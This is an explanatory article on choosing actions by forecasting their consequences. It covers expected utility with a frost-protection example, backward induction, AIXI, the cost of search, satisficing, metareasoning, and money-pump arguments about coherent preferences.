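# Choosing actions by forecasting their consequences

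## What it means to choose by forecasting consequences

Consequentialist reasoning means choosing an action because of what the agent forecasts it will lead to. For example, a traveller goes to the airport to be in Oxford that evening. A chess program searches its possible moves and the replies to them, then plays the move with the best expected result. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose, applies the same analysis to travellers, chess programs, families, companies and states.

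To choose by forecasting consequences is to identify a set of possible actions, forecast the consequences of each, compare the forecasts by some criterion, and select the action that comes out best. Statisticians divide the procedure in much the same way. *Outline of decision analysis*, a page in the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, defines a set of possible outcomes and a set of possible decisions, assigns each decision a probability distribution over the outcomes and each outcome a utility, and selects the decision with the highest expected utility.

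### The grower's problem

A grower has a crop worth 100, and frost may come tonight. Doing nothing is free, but a frost then destroys everything. Sprinklers cost 10 to run and save half the crop in a frost. Heaters cost 40 and save all of it. If p is the probability of frost, the grower faces this table:

| Action | No frost | Frost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 − 100p |
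| Run sprinklers | 90 | 40 | 90 − 50p |
| Light heaters | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The rows are actions, the options open to the agent at the moment of choice. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, adds that the agent must be able to perform or forgo each one. The states are frost and no frost. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An outcome is what results from an action in a given state, here the value the grower has left in the morning. Savage called this a "consequence" and included anything that might happen to a person, including money, health and the approval of friends.

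A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident the agent is that a state holds. A forecast is the agent's prediction of an action's outcome, usually given as a probability for each possible outcome. If p is 0.3, the forecast for the sprinklers is 90 with probability 0.7 and 40 with probability 0.3. Utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. For now, the grower's utilities equal the figures in the table. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent may meet.

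The grower chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. A grower who looked only at the worst case would instead light the heaters every night. At p = 0.1, the expected utilities of doing nothing, running the sprinklers and lighting the heaters are 90, 85 and 60, so doing nothing is best. At p = 0.3 they are 70, 75 and 60, so the sprinklers are best. At p = 0.7 they are 30, 55 and 60, so the heaters are best. The best action changes from doing nothing to the sprinklers at p = 0.2, where 100 − 100p = 90 − 50p, and from the sprinklers to the heaters at p = 0.6, where 90 − 50p = 60.

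At p = 0.3 the grower runs the sprinklers even though frost is unlikely, because the loss from a frost is large enough to outweigh the small cost of running them on a night without one. At p = 0.1 the grower does nothing and has a one in ten chance of losing the whole crop. If frost does come, doing nothing was still the right decision by this procedure, which compares actions by their forecast consequences at the time of choice.

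### States, outcomes and policies

Savage used the example of a cook making an omelet to explain precisely what an action is. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. A rotten egg in the bowl ruins the other five, while using the saucer means an extra dish to wash. Formally, an action is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world, so two actions with the same outcome in every state count as the same action.

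People often do not know what an action would lead to even when they know the state. A cook, for example, may be unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelet. Savage's solution was to include the missing knowledge in the states. The cook then faces four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is bad and whether a bad egg spoils an omelet. A grower with an unreliable pump can likewise distinguish frost with a working pump from frost with a broken one. This method works in general, but each unanswered question multiplies the number of states.

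A table like the grower's requires that the agent's action not change the probabilities of the states. Lighting heaters does not change the weather, so the same value of p applies in every row. In Bradley's example, handing out free condoms reduces the rate at which infections pass between people, but it may also encourage more sexual activity. A table with "much activity" and "little activity" as its columns would then need different probabilities in each row. The formulation in Stan's outline avoids this problem because the agent forecasts the outcomes separately for each decision.

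When one choice leads to another, the options to compare are policies, or whole plans. Savage proposed treating each plan as a single decision, so the cook should consider "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" and its rivals instead of "break into bowl". Suppose that at midnight a thermometer will show the grower for certain whether frost is coming, and that the heaters still work if lit then. The policy "wait, and light the heaters only if the reading is bad" yields 100 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3, an average of 88. The best of the three original actions, running the sprinklers, ignores the thermometer and averages 75, so a grower who compared only those three would miss the better plan.

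Savage recognised that the principle, taken to its limit, requires a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of life and pick one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. In practice, they apply the procedure to a small part of the world. Savage could give no general rule for choosing that part and thought it a matter of judgement and experience. Bradley suggests, as a partial guide, including a feature in the description if the choice is sensitive to the values it might reasonably take and the agent is able to judge those values. For the grower, the difference between a frost probability of 0.35 and one of 0.45 fails the first test, because running the sprinklers is the better choice at both.

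### Where the idea came from

The grower's table treats value and utility as the same thing. They can differ, and the idea of averaging utilities arose from cases where they do. Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a 1738 Latin paper, considered a merchant who ships goods from Amsterdam to Petersburg. The goods will fetch 10,000 rubles if they arrive, but five ships in a hundred sink, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The merchant would receive 9,500 rubles on average without insurance and a certain 9,200 with it, so if he averages money, he should never insure. Bernoulli assumed instead that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns. On that assumption, the merchant should decline the insurance only if he owns more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo. Like the grower, he switches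 actions at a threshold, which in his case is a level of wealth.

*Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (Zappia, 2026) traces the long period when Bernoulli's rule was out of favour. The economists Jevons and Marshall accepted that extra wealth brings diminishing utility but rejected the rule's averaging of utilities, because they saw no way to separate the value of the prizes from the pleasure or displeasure of gambling. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote an essay showing how to measure a person's degrees of belief and utilities together. It was published in 1931, after his death, but economists took little notice of it for some twenty years. Meanwhile, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived the rule in 1947 by deriving it from axioms about preference, taking the probabilities as given. In his 1954 book, Savage extended the result to probabilities that express only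 a person's own confidence, and his division of the problem into states, consequences and acts became standard.

### Consequentialist cognition

These writers treated the procedure mainly as a standard of consistent choice, but we can also ask what an agent must be able to do before anyone can expect it to choose this way. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies based on their predicted consequences. The agent does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. To reason this way, an agent needs both a preference over ends and the ability to predict which means lead to them. People who argue about what an agent will do often mention only the preference.

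The entry's example is a machine that prefers outcomes with more paperclips. To infer that it would try to improve its own intelligence, we have to assume that it can forecast what happens if it improves itself and if it doesn't, that it forecasts more paperclips if it does, that it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, and that it acts on that ranking. If any of these assumptions is false, the inference fails. Similarly, a grower who badly wants to save the crop but doesn't know that sprinklers protect against frost will leave them off.

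Agents also differ in how far their forecasts reach. A chess program chooses moves by forecasting only what happens on the board. A person can foresee that a move will win the game, that winning the game will win a tournament, and that the prize money will pay for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. Arbital describes this ability to follow events from one domain into another as a critical part of human intelligence. One way to find such a chain of events is backward chaining, in which the agent starts from the goal of getting milk and works back step by step through what would bring it about, until it reaches something it can do now.

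An observer can sometimes predict the outcome of a series of actions better than the individual actions. When a chess player faces a much weaker opponent, a spectator is more confident that the stronger player will win than about any particular move. Arbital makes the stronger claim that, as play rises well above the human level, no description such as "it tries to control the centre" will take priority over "it makes the moves that win". A reader of the entry objected that an expert might still be able to tell two superhuman programs apart by style, if one were daring and the other cautious. The objection seems right about style, but the claim can still hold, because it excludes a program that plays the daring move when that move loses. A program may still favour the daring move where several moves win equally well.

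### Consequentialism in ethics

The word "consequentialism" has an older meaning in moral philosophy that is easy to confuse with the one used here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the ethical theory as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Consequentialist reasoning is a way of choosing acts, whether or not they are right. A burglar who picks the house with the open window because he expects to get in quietly is reasoning from consequences, without holding any moral theory.

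Accepting consequentialism also doesn't commit a person to choosing by forecasting. In one version of the theory, whether an act is right depends on its actual consequences, whatever anyone foresaw. If the crop were all that mattered, the grower who did nothing at p = 0.1 and then lost everything would have acted wrongly by this standard, despite following the forecasting procedure correctly. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend making moral decisions mainly by rules. Someone who followed that advice would keep a promise because a rule requires it, without forecasting the consequences in each case.

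### Systems that only appear to look ahead

Arbital calls a system pseudoconsequentialist if it behaves in some ways as if it chose actions for their future results, but no explicit model or forecast produces the behaviour. Natural selection is the largest example. Spiders weave webs that catch prey because earlier spiders whose genes led to useful webs left more descendants. A rat that runs a familiar maze may be repeating the turns that earlier brought it to food. A program that learned the video game Pong by trial and reward may likewise repeat whatever won before, without representing what would happen if the paddle moved elsewhere.

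In all these cases, past consequences selected the behaviour, and it keeps having the same consequences as long as the environment stays the same. During that time, an observer may be unable to tell whether the system forecasts consequences. Suppose the grower has a neighbour who never forecasts and runs the sprinklers every spring night because that paid best in earlier years. If the probability of frost stays at 0.3, the two farms look identical.

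The grower and the neighbour act differently when something changes. If both farms switch to a variety that frost cannot harm, doing nothing yields 100 with or without frost, and running the sprinklers yields 90. The grower works this out and leaves the sprinklers off that evening. The neighbour keeps running them, losing 10 a night, until enough disappointing results wear down the habit. Arbital's example from evolution is birth control. Natural selection shaped human desires in an environment where sex tended to produce children, and those desires persist now that it often does not. Experiments on habits and goals in animals use the same kind of test.

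The grower, however, adjusts at once only because they know about the new variety and include it in the forecast. A forecaster who had not heard about it would calculate correctly from the old table and run the sprinklers, just as the neighbour does. A failure to adjust is therefore good evidence of habit only when the agent had the relevant information and could have used it.

Learning and forecasting can also be mixed. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on evolution and human motives, gives the example of fatty food. A nonhuman brain cannot foresee that a child who eats fat now will live through the winter. Evolution instead produced brains in which fatty food triggers a reward, and each animal learns for itself which prey tastes best. Such an animal can adapt to new prey within its lifetime, but the reward itself changes only over generations. *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*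 notes that learning has a large overhead, which an animal born with the right response avoids. Where conditions hardly vary, the ability to learn may not be worth that overhead.

Systems that imitate are harder to classify. A program that copies a human expert as exactly as possible picks each action because the expert would have taken it, which does not look like consequentialist reasoning. But Arbital argues that if the expert plans ahead and the copy is accurate even in unfamiliar situations, the program must represent that planning internally.

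## How choosing becomes an optimisation problem

A short formula describes what the grower does. Call the set of available actions A. For each action a in A, the agent computes a score

f(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the forecast probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The score is the action's expected utility, such as the 75 that the sprinklers average at a frost probability of 0.3. The agent then takes the action

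argmax f(a), over all a in A.

Argmax returns the option with the highest score. In the grower's problem, the maximum score is 75, and the argmax is the action "run the sprinklers".

The set A determines which answers are possible. P contains the agent's beliefs about how the world would respond, which in Stan's outline typically come from a model fitted to observed data. U contains the agent's preferences. An observer who sees only the choice often cannot separate beliefs from preferences. If the heaters are burning, the grower may think frost very likely, or may dread losing the crop out of proportion to its price.

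Some changes to U don't affect the choice. If the grower multiplies every utility by a positive number c and adds a constant d, each score f(a) becomes c × f(a) + d, because the probabilities for each action add up to 1. The scores keep their order, so the grower can count in dollars or cents and put the zero of the scale anywhere. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states this rule for any real c, but c has to be positive. A negative c reverses the ranking, and c = 0 makes every action tie. A loss that frost causes whatever the grower does, such as 20 for burst pipes, doesn't affect the choice either, because it lowers all three scores by 20p.

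Other changes to the utilities keep the outcomes in the same order but alter the choice. Suppose the grower replaces each utility with its square root. At p = 0.1, the expected utility of doing nothing falls from 90 to 9 and that of the sprinklers falls from 85 to 9.17, so the sprinklers become the better choice. Utilities therefore have to express how much better one outcome is than another when outcomes are uncertain, although their order is enough when the agent knows what each action leads to.

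### What the formula takes for granted

An agent needs a list of options before it can compute an argmax. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) counts the alternatives among the "givens" of a model of choice, which are not themselves objects of rational calculation. In the 1955 version, Simon wrote that selecting these givens involves implicit assumptions about which variables the agent controls and which it must take as fixed. Suppose a buyer would pay 80 for the crop this afternoon, but the grower never thinks of selling. At p = 0.3 the grower correctly calculates that running the sprinklers is the best option on the list, with an average of 75, and so misses the 80 from selling.

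Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that scoring every available action and taking the best one is harder than it may seem, because it isn't obvious which actions are available. They cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects designs, was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. It would have done so in a simulation, but on real hardware it used the circuit tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A designer thinking only of ordinary circuits would not have listed this among the available actions.

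The formula also treats outcomes as a function of actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to a video game, which turns a sequence of button presses into a sequence of pictures. Each action then has one score, however the agent chose it. That assumption can fail even in simple ways. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat if it computes too much, so that how it decides affects the outcome. Saying what an action would lead to is harder still when the agent is part of the environment it models.

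A maximum may also fail to exist. Suppose a person receives whatever number they name, provided it is below 1. For any such number x, (x + 1)/2 is larger and still below 1, so no option is best. The person can still choose a number within a small margin of 1, such as 0.995 if the margin is 0.01.

A finite list of options with finite scores always has a best one, but an endless future can make the scores infinite. One unit of reward a day and two units a day both add up to infinity, so these totals can't rank them. Leike and Hutter guarantee that an optimal policy exists by assuming finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards, and a finite sum for the weights on future rewards. Several actions may share the highest score, in which case the agent can choose any of them. At p = 0.2, for example, doing nothing and running the sprinklers both average 80.

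### Looking more than one step ahead

An action now often affects which actions are available later. Suppose the grower has no sprinklers and only enough fuel to heat the crop for one night. Burning the fuel costs 40, and the crop is worth 100 if it survives. The probability of frost is 0.5 tonight and 0.6 tomorrow night.

A grower who looks one night ahead compares 100 − 40 = 60 for heating with 0.5 × 100 = 50 for saving the fuel, and lights the heaters. To look two nights ahead, the grower can begin with tomorrow evening, when one of three situations will hold:

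| Situation tomorrow evening | Heat | Do not heat | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop alive, fuel left | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Crop alive, no fuel | not possible | 40 | 40 |
| Crop dead | −40 if fuel is left | 0 | 0 |

The value of each situation is the score of the best action in it, and the grower can use these values to score tonight's actions. Heating tonight costs 40 and leaves a live crop with no fuel, worth 40, so it scores 0. Saving the fuel leaves a live crop with fuel, worth 60, unless frost kills the crop. The chance of frost tonight is 0.5, so saving the fuel scores 0.5 × 60 = 30. The grower should therefore save the fuel, despite the risk of losing the crop tonight. Heating tonight would be better only if tomorrow's probability of frost were below 0.2.

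This method is called backward induction, and the equation behind it bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. If Vₜ(s) is the value of being in situation s at step t, then

Vₜ(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + Vₜ₊₁(s′)],

where the sum runs over the situations s′ that might follow and r is the immediate gain or cost. This is the one-step formula again, with the value of the next situation included in the utility. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes that Bellman's equation formally solves the problem of acting in an uncertain world if the agent knows the true probabilities.

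Backward induction produces a policy, which specifies an action for each situation that might arise. The grower who saves the fuel tonight will light the heaters tomorrow only if the crop is still alive. A grower who committed tonight to heating tomorrow regardless would average 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 instead of 30, because half the time the crop would already be dead and the fuel would be wasted.

Backward induction can also save a lot of work. With ten loads of fuel and a season of 30 nights, there are about 53 million ways to choose which nights to heat. But on any evening the grower can be in only 12 relevant situations, because the crop is either dead or alive with zero to ten loads left. Backward induction therefore needs at most 360 comparisons. This works because the situation includes everything about the past that affects the future. If the agent can observe only part of the situation,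 planning becomes much harder, and Leike and Hutter cite proofs that no algorithm can solve every such problem.

### AIXI as the limiting case

Hutter extended this kind of planning to an agent that starts out not knowing what environment it is in. His idealised agent, AIXI, lives for m steps. At each step k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. If T is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, AIXI chooses its action by the rule

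aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The parentheses after each operator show what it ranges over. The last sum includes every program q for which T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The square bracket contains the total reward over the rest of AIXI's life, which is the utility. The last sum supplies the forecast. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment, which takes in AIXI's actions and puts out observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has perceived so far, followed by the future under consideration. A program that is ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so making a program ten bits longer cuts its weight to about a thousandth. These weights are AIXI's prior, and it learns by discarding programs that its experience contradicts.

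The alternating sums and maxima in the middle are backward induction. Each sum averages over what AIXI might perceive next, and each maximum selects the best action given what AIXI will have perceived by then. The order matters for the same reason the grower checks whether the crop is alive before lighting the heaters. The first operator is an argmax because AIXI needs an action for the present step, but only the value of acting well for later steps. The weights do not add up to 1, but this does not affect which action is chosen, because dividing them by the total weight of the programs that fit the past would multiply every score by the same positive number.

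Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted in this way. Another agent may do better in a particular environment.

No computer can carry out the calculation. To find the weight of a possible future, it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs produce that future. Some programs run forever without producing the next symbol, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, raising its estimate each time one produced the right output, but it could never determine how much weight was still missing. Ties make this worse. Leike and Hutter point out that although it is easy to choose between two equally good actions, it is hard to determine that they are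 equally good.

A function is limit-computable if some program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if there is no way to tell when it has done so. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI as originally defined with an infinite horizon is not limit-computable for at least some choices of universal computer, although Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012. Their results also show that AIXI with a finite lifetime, as in the formula, is not computable, but they do not settle whether it is limit-computable. The infinite-horizon version becomes limit-computable if the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best and value is defined recursively, as in Bellman's definition.

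Researchers have built programs that approximate AIXI on a small scale. According to Hutter, one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance. Genewein and colleagues think the algorithms guaranteed to approach AIXI are still impractical. Brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing computation to make steady gains.

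### The cost of search

Search also takes a lot of computing time in problems that a computer could solve in principle. With 10 actions at each of 10 steps, there are 10 billion plans. A computer that scores a million plans a second would need nearly three hours to score them all, and an eleventh step would raise that to more than a day. If each action can turn out in two ways, there are 20¹⁰ possible histories over ten steps, or about 10 trillion.

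Pruning reduces the number of plans to forecast by discarding groups that cannot contain the best one. Suppose the grower faces several nights of frost and has an offer of 80 for the crop today. Any plan that begins with lighting the heaters yields at most 100 − 40 = 60, so the grower can reject all such plans without forecasting the later nights. In the example with 10 actions and 10 steps, rejecting one first action removes a billion plans.

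Pruning by a reliable bound never discards the only best plan, but limiting the depth of the search can. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) notes that classical game-playing programs use both methods. The grower made the wrong choice with a horizon of one night because the calculation gave saved fuel no value. An agent can often correct for this by estimating the value of the situations where its search stops. If the grower knew that tomorrow evening a live crop would be worth 60 with fuel and 40 without it, looking one night ahead would be enough.

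Backward chaining reduces the search because the agent considers only actions that could help bring about its goal. If 10 actions are possible at each step but only two could produce what the next step requires, a chain of 10 steps leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities instead of 10 billion. Each intermediate requirement becomes an instrumental goal. Unlike backward induction, backward chaining finds ways to reach a goal without calculating their value, so the agent still has to compare the resources they need, their risks and their side effects.

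An agent that can't examine every option must decide which ones to consider. In *On the instrumental value of hypothetical and counterfactual thought*, Icard, Cushman and Knobe simulated agents choosing among 10, 25 or 100 actions with unknown probabilities of success. Before choosing, the agents could imagine trying some of the actions and learn from the results. Agents that favoured imagining actions they already rated highly almost always did better than otherwise similar agents that did not, because choosing well requires telling the best action from the second best, and accurate estimates of bad actions are of little use for that.

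The result did not hold when all but a few of 25 actions were bad. Agents that favoured promising actions then tended to find one good action and keep returning to it, while agents that sought information surveyed the whole set and eventually found the best. The differences between agents also disappeared when they could think carefully about ten or so of the 25 actions at the moment of choice.

### Satisficing

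Simon wanted to replace the economists' perfectly rational agent with one whose behaviour is "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets that level.

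In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes a traveller booking a hotel room for a conference. She takes the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This rule saves effort, but it ignores how far a room surpasses each requirement and does not let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. She may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely satisfactory one near her price limit.

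The result can also depend on the order of search. At p = 0.3, a grower with an aspiration of 70 who first considers doing nothing will accept it and never discover that the sprinklers average 75. Stopping there is a mistake if finding the sprinklers would have cost less than the 5 they would have added. However, satisficing works in some cases where optimisation cannot. There is no largest number below 1, but a person asked to name it can settle for the first number they find that is at least 0.99.

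### When further thought is worth its cost

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated when to stop thinking as itself a decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing that computation and then continuing optimally, minus the total penalty for all the computations involved. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop and act.

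The midnight thermometer raised the grower's average from 75 to 88 at p = 0.3, so a calculation that revealed the same information would be worth running if it cost less than 13. A calculation that cannot change the action is worth nothing, however much it improves the forecast. For example, the grower gains nothing by narrowing down a frost probability that lies between 0.35 and 0.45, because the sprinklers are the best choice throughout that range.

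The simpler rule of considering one computation at a time and stopping when none is worth its cost can end the search too early. Suppose frost is certain, so that the heaters yield 60. The grower also has a free spray that saves the whole crop if it suits both the plants and the temperature. Each condition holds independently with probability 0.5, and checking either one costs 4. Before any checks, the spray has an expected value of 25. One favourable check raises this to 50, which is still below 60, so a single check cannot change the choice. But a grower who checks one condition, and then the other if the first holds, has a one in four chance of gaining 40. The average gain is 10, and the average cost of checking is 6.

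Hay and colleagues prove that looking only one computation ahead can lead to stopping too early, but never to continuing when the optimal policy would stop. They also show that the optimal policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For the grower at p = 0.3, that means at most 13 computations on average if each costs 1.

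An optimal agent can sometimes put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. The agent simulates the uncertain option to find out which rate is correct. After equal numbers of successes and failures, it knows no more than it did at the start, so it has just as much reason to continue. Longer runs of this kind are increasingly unlikely, but there is no fixed limit on their length.

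Choosing computations well also takes computation. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, derived hardness results for three versions of the problem that most real systems would have to handle. Thorstad describes a possible regress. A person deciding how much to save for retirement can first decide how to deliberate, and before that, how to choose a way of deliberating. Each added level makes the problem much harder, and the benefits soon diminish. In practice, an agent has to stop and follow a rule it has not evaluated.

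### Whether satisficing is a form of optimisation

In some problems, satisficing is the optimal policy once the effort of searching is taken into account. Suppose the values of hotel rooms are spread evenly between 0 and 100, each inspection subtracts 2 from the traveller's payoff, and she can return to any room she has seen. If the best room so far is worth z, inspecting one more will improve on it by an average of (100 − z)²/200, which equals 2 when z = 80. The optimal policy is therefore to take the first room worth at least 80, which is satisficing with an aspiration level of 80. On average, she inspects five rooms and takes one worth 90, so her payoff is 80 after subtracting 10 for the inspections. If she insisted on a room worth at least 95, she would inspect 20 rooms on average and her payoff would be only 57.5. If each inspection subtracted 8, the best aspiration level would fall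 to 60.

This derivation assumes that the traveller knows how the values are distributed, how much effort an inspection takes and how to weigh breakfast against distance on a single scale. Simon's satisficer may know none of these things. Someone could still claim that she optimises once we count the hidden effort of searching, but if we infer that effort from where she stopped, any stopping point will look optimal. We can test the claim only by measuring the effort separately. Thorstad also notes that in some settings simple rules reliably lead to better decisions than complex ones, even if we ignore the effort they save.

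Satisficing replaces optimisation as a way of choosing, because the agent compares each option with a threshold instead of looking for the best. We can still use optimisation to set or evaluate the threshold. Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. By that standard, the traveller's choice is rational if satisficing was a sensible way to look for a room. Thorstad objects that we need to judge acts separately from the deliberation behind them. The traveller may have used a good method and still booked a worse room than the one she passed over.

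## Ranking outcomes

If the grower knows that frost will come tonight, the outcome of each action is easy to forecast. Doing nothing leads to an outcome of 0, running the sprinklers to 40 and lighting the heaters to 60, so the grower can rank the actions by ranking these outcomes. Only the order matters, so the grower would still choose the heaters if the values were 1, 2 and 3.

X ≿ Y means that the agent likes outcome X at least as much as outcome Y. The agent's preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. They must also be transitive, meaning that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. The agent is indifferent between X and Y if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X. It strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X.

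When there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity are enough to give each one a number that reflects its rank. Let u(X) count the outcomes that the agent likes no more than X, including X itself. For the grower, the heaters' outcome gets 3, the sprinklers' gets 2 and a dead crop gets 1. If X ≿ Y, transitivity means that every outcome counted for Y also counts for X, so u(X) is at least as large as u(Y). If the preference is strict, X counts towards its own total but not towards Y's, so u(X) is larger. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases. Economists call such numbers ordinal utilities because they represent only the order.

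### A ranking that numbers cannot represent

With infinitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ranking may have no numerical version. Suppose the grower ranks mornings by the amount of fruit saved and considers a good night's sleep only when two mornings tie on fruit. This ordering is lexical, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of real numbers represents such an ordering if the first quantity varies continuously.

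To see why, suppose that such an assignment u exists. For each amount of fruit x, the grower prefers x with a good night to x with a bad one, so u gives these outcomes two different numbers, with an interval between them. The grower also prefers a larger amount with a bad night to a smaller amount with a good one, so the intervals for different amounts never overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each amount has a fraction of its own. But all fractions can be arranged in a single list, and no list can include every amount on a continuous scale. There are therefore too few fractions for each amount to have its own, so u cannot exist.

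The grower can still compare any two mornings, and these preferences never form a cycle. The difficulty disappears if the grower measures in steps. For example, if fruit comes in whole kilograms and sleep in whole minutes up to 600, the score 1,000 × kilograms + minutes reproduces the lexical order.

### Money pumps

Failures of transitivity are more serious, and they can come from rules that look sensible. Suppose someone compares slices of pizza by taste, fillingness and healthiness, and prefers whichever slice does better on two of the three. Onion ranks first for taste, second for fillingness and third for healthiness. Pineapple ranks second for taste, third for fillingness and first for healthiness. Mushroom ranks third for taste, first for fillingness and second for healthiness. The person then prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No numbers can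 represent these preferences, because onion would need a higher score than itself.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses the same three toppings to show what such preferences can cost. In his version only one of the swaps costs a cent. If the person would pay a cent for each swap, starting with a mushroom slice and a dollar, a single round goes as follows:

| Step | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
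|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | mushroom | $1.00 |
| 1 | mushroom and 1 cent | pineapple | $0.99 |
| 2 | pineapple and 1 cent | onion | $0.98 |
| 3 | onion and 1 cent | mushroom | $0.97 |

After 33 rounds the person holds the original slice and one cent. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The person has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, refusing every swap) is better in some way the person cares about and worse in none.

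The example assumes that the person values money and has preferences strong enough to pay for. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who doubts this can imagine a stronger preference, such as not wanting their house to burn down, and can treat the cent as a stand-in for the time wasted on the swaps. He also shows that a money pump doesn't need a swindler, using an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in which a person with cyclic preferences among three Californian cities keeps paying for taxis.

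A more serious assumption is that the person doesn't look ahead. Suppose they know that the three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the sequence. At step 3 they would swap onion for mushroom, so accepting at step 2 would leave them with mushroom and 97 cents. They prefer to keep pineapple and 99 cents, so they refuse the second offer. They have paid one cent for a slice they like better than the one they started with, and nobody has exploited them.

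The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a sequence of offers that takes money from people who do look ahead. The person starts with the onion slice and a dollar. They can first pay a cent to keep the onion slice and hear no more offers. If they refuse, they can swap it for pineapple, which also ends the sequence. If they refuse that too, they can swap it for mushroom. They would accept mushroom at the last step, since they prefer it to onion. So they would accept pineapple at the step before, since they prefer it to mushroom. They foresee this and pay the cent at the start, because they prefer onion and 99 cents to pineapple and a dollar. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept the onion slice and the whole dollar.

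This version still assumes that the person will act on their preferences at each later step. Someone who could stick to a plan to refuse every offer would lose nothing, but they would have to turn down a mushroom slice that they prefer to the one in their hand.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also lack a preference between two outcomes without being indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) distinguishes the two cases by slightly improving one of the options. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not produce one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness and rules out a numerical ranking. If the egg and the album had the same number,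 the egg plus a dollar would have a higher one, and the person would have to prefer it to the album.

A money pump for such a person, which Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang, might work like this. The person has the egg and one dollar. A dealer offers the album in exchange for both, and the person, who has no preference, may agree. The dealer then offers to trade the egg back for the album but keep the dollar, and the person may agree again. After both trades, the person has the egg but has lost the dollar.

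Here the person's preferences permit each swap without requiring it. Thornley points out that an agent can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the person has already turned down the egg and a dollar, so they refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

He also proves that following this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B to C, but the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Every option available after turning down A was therefore worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would not have turned it down.

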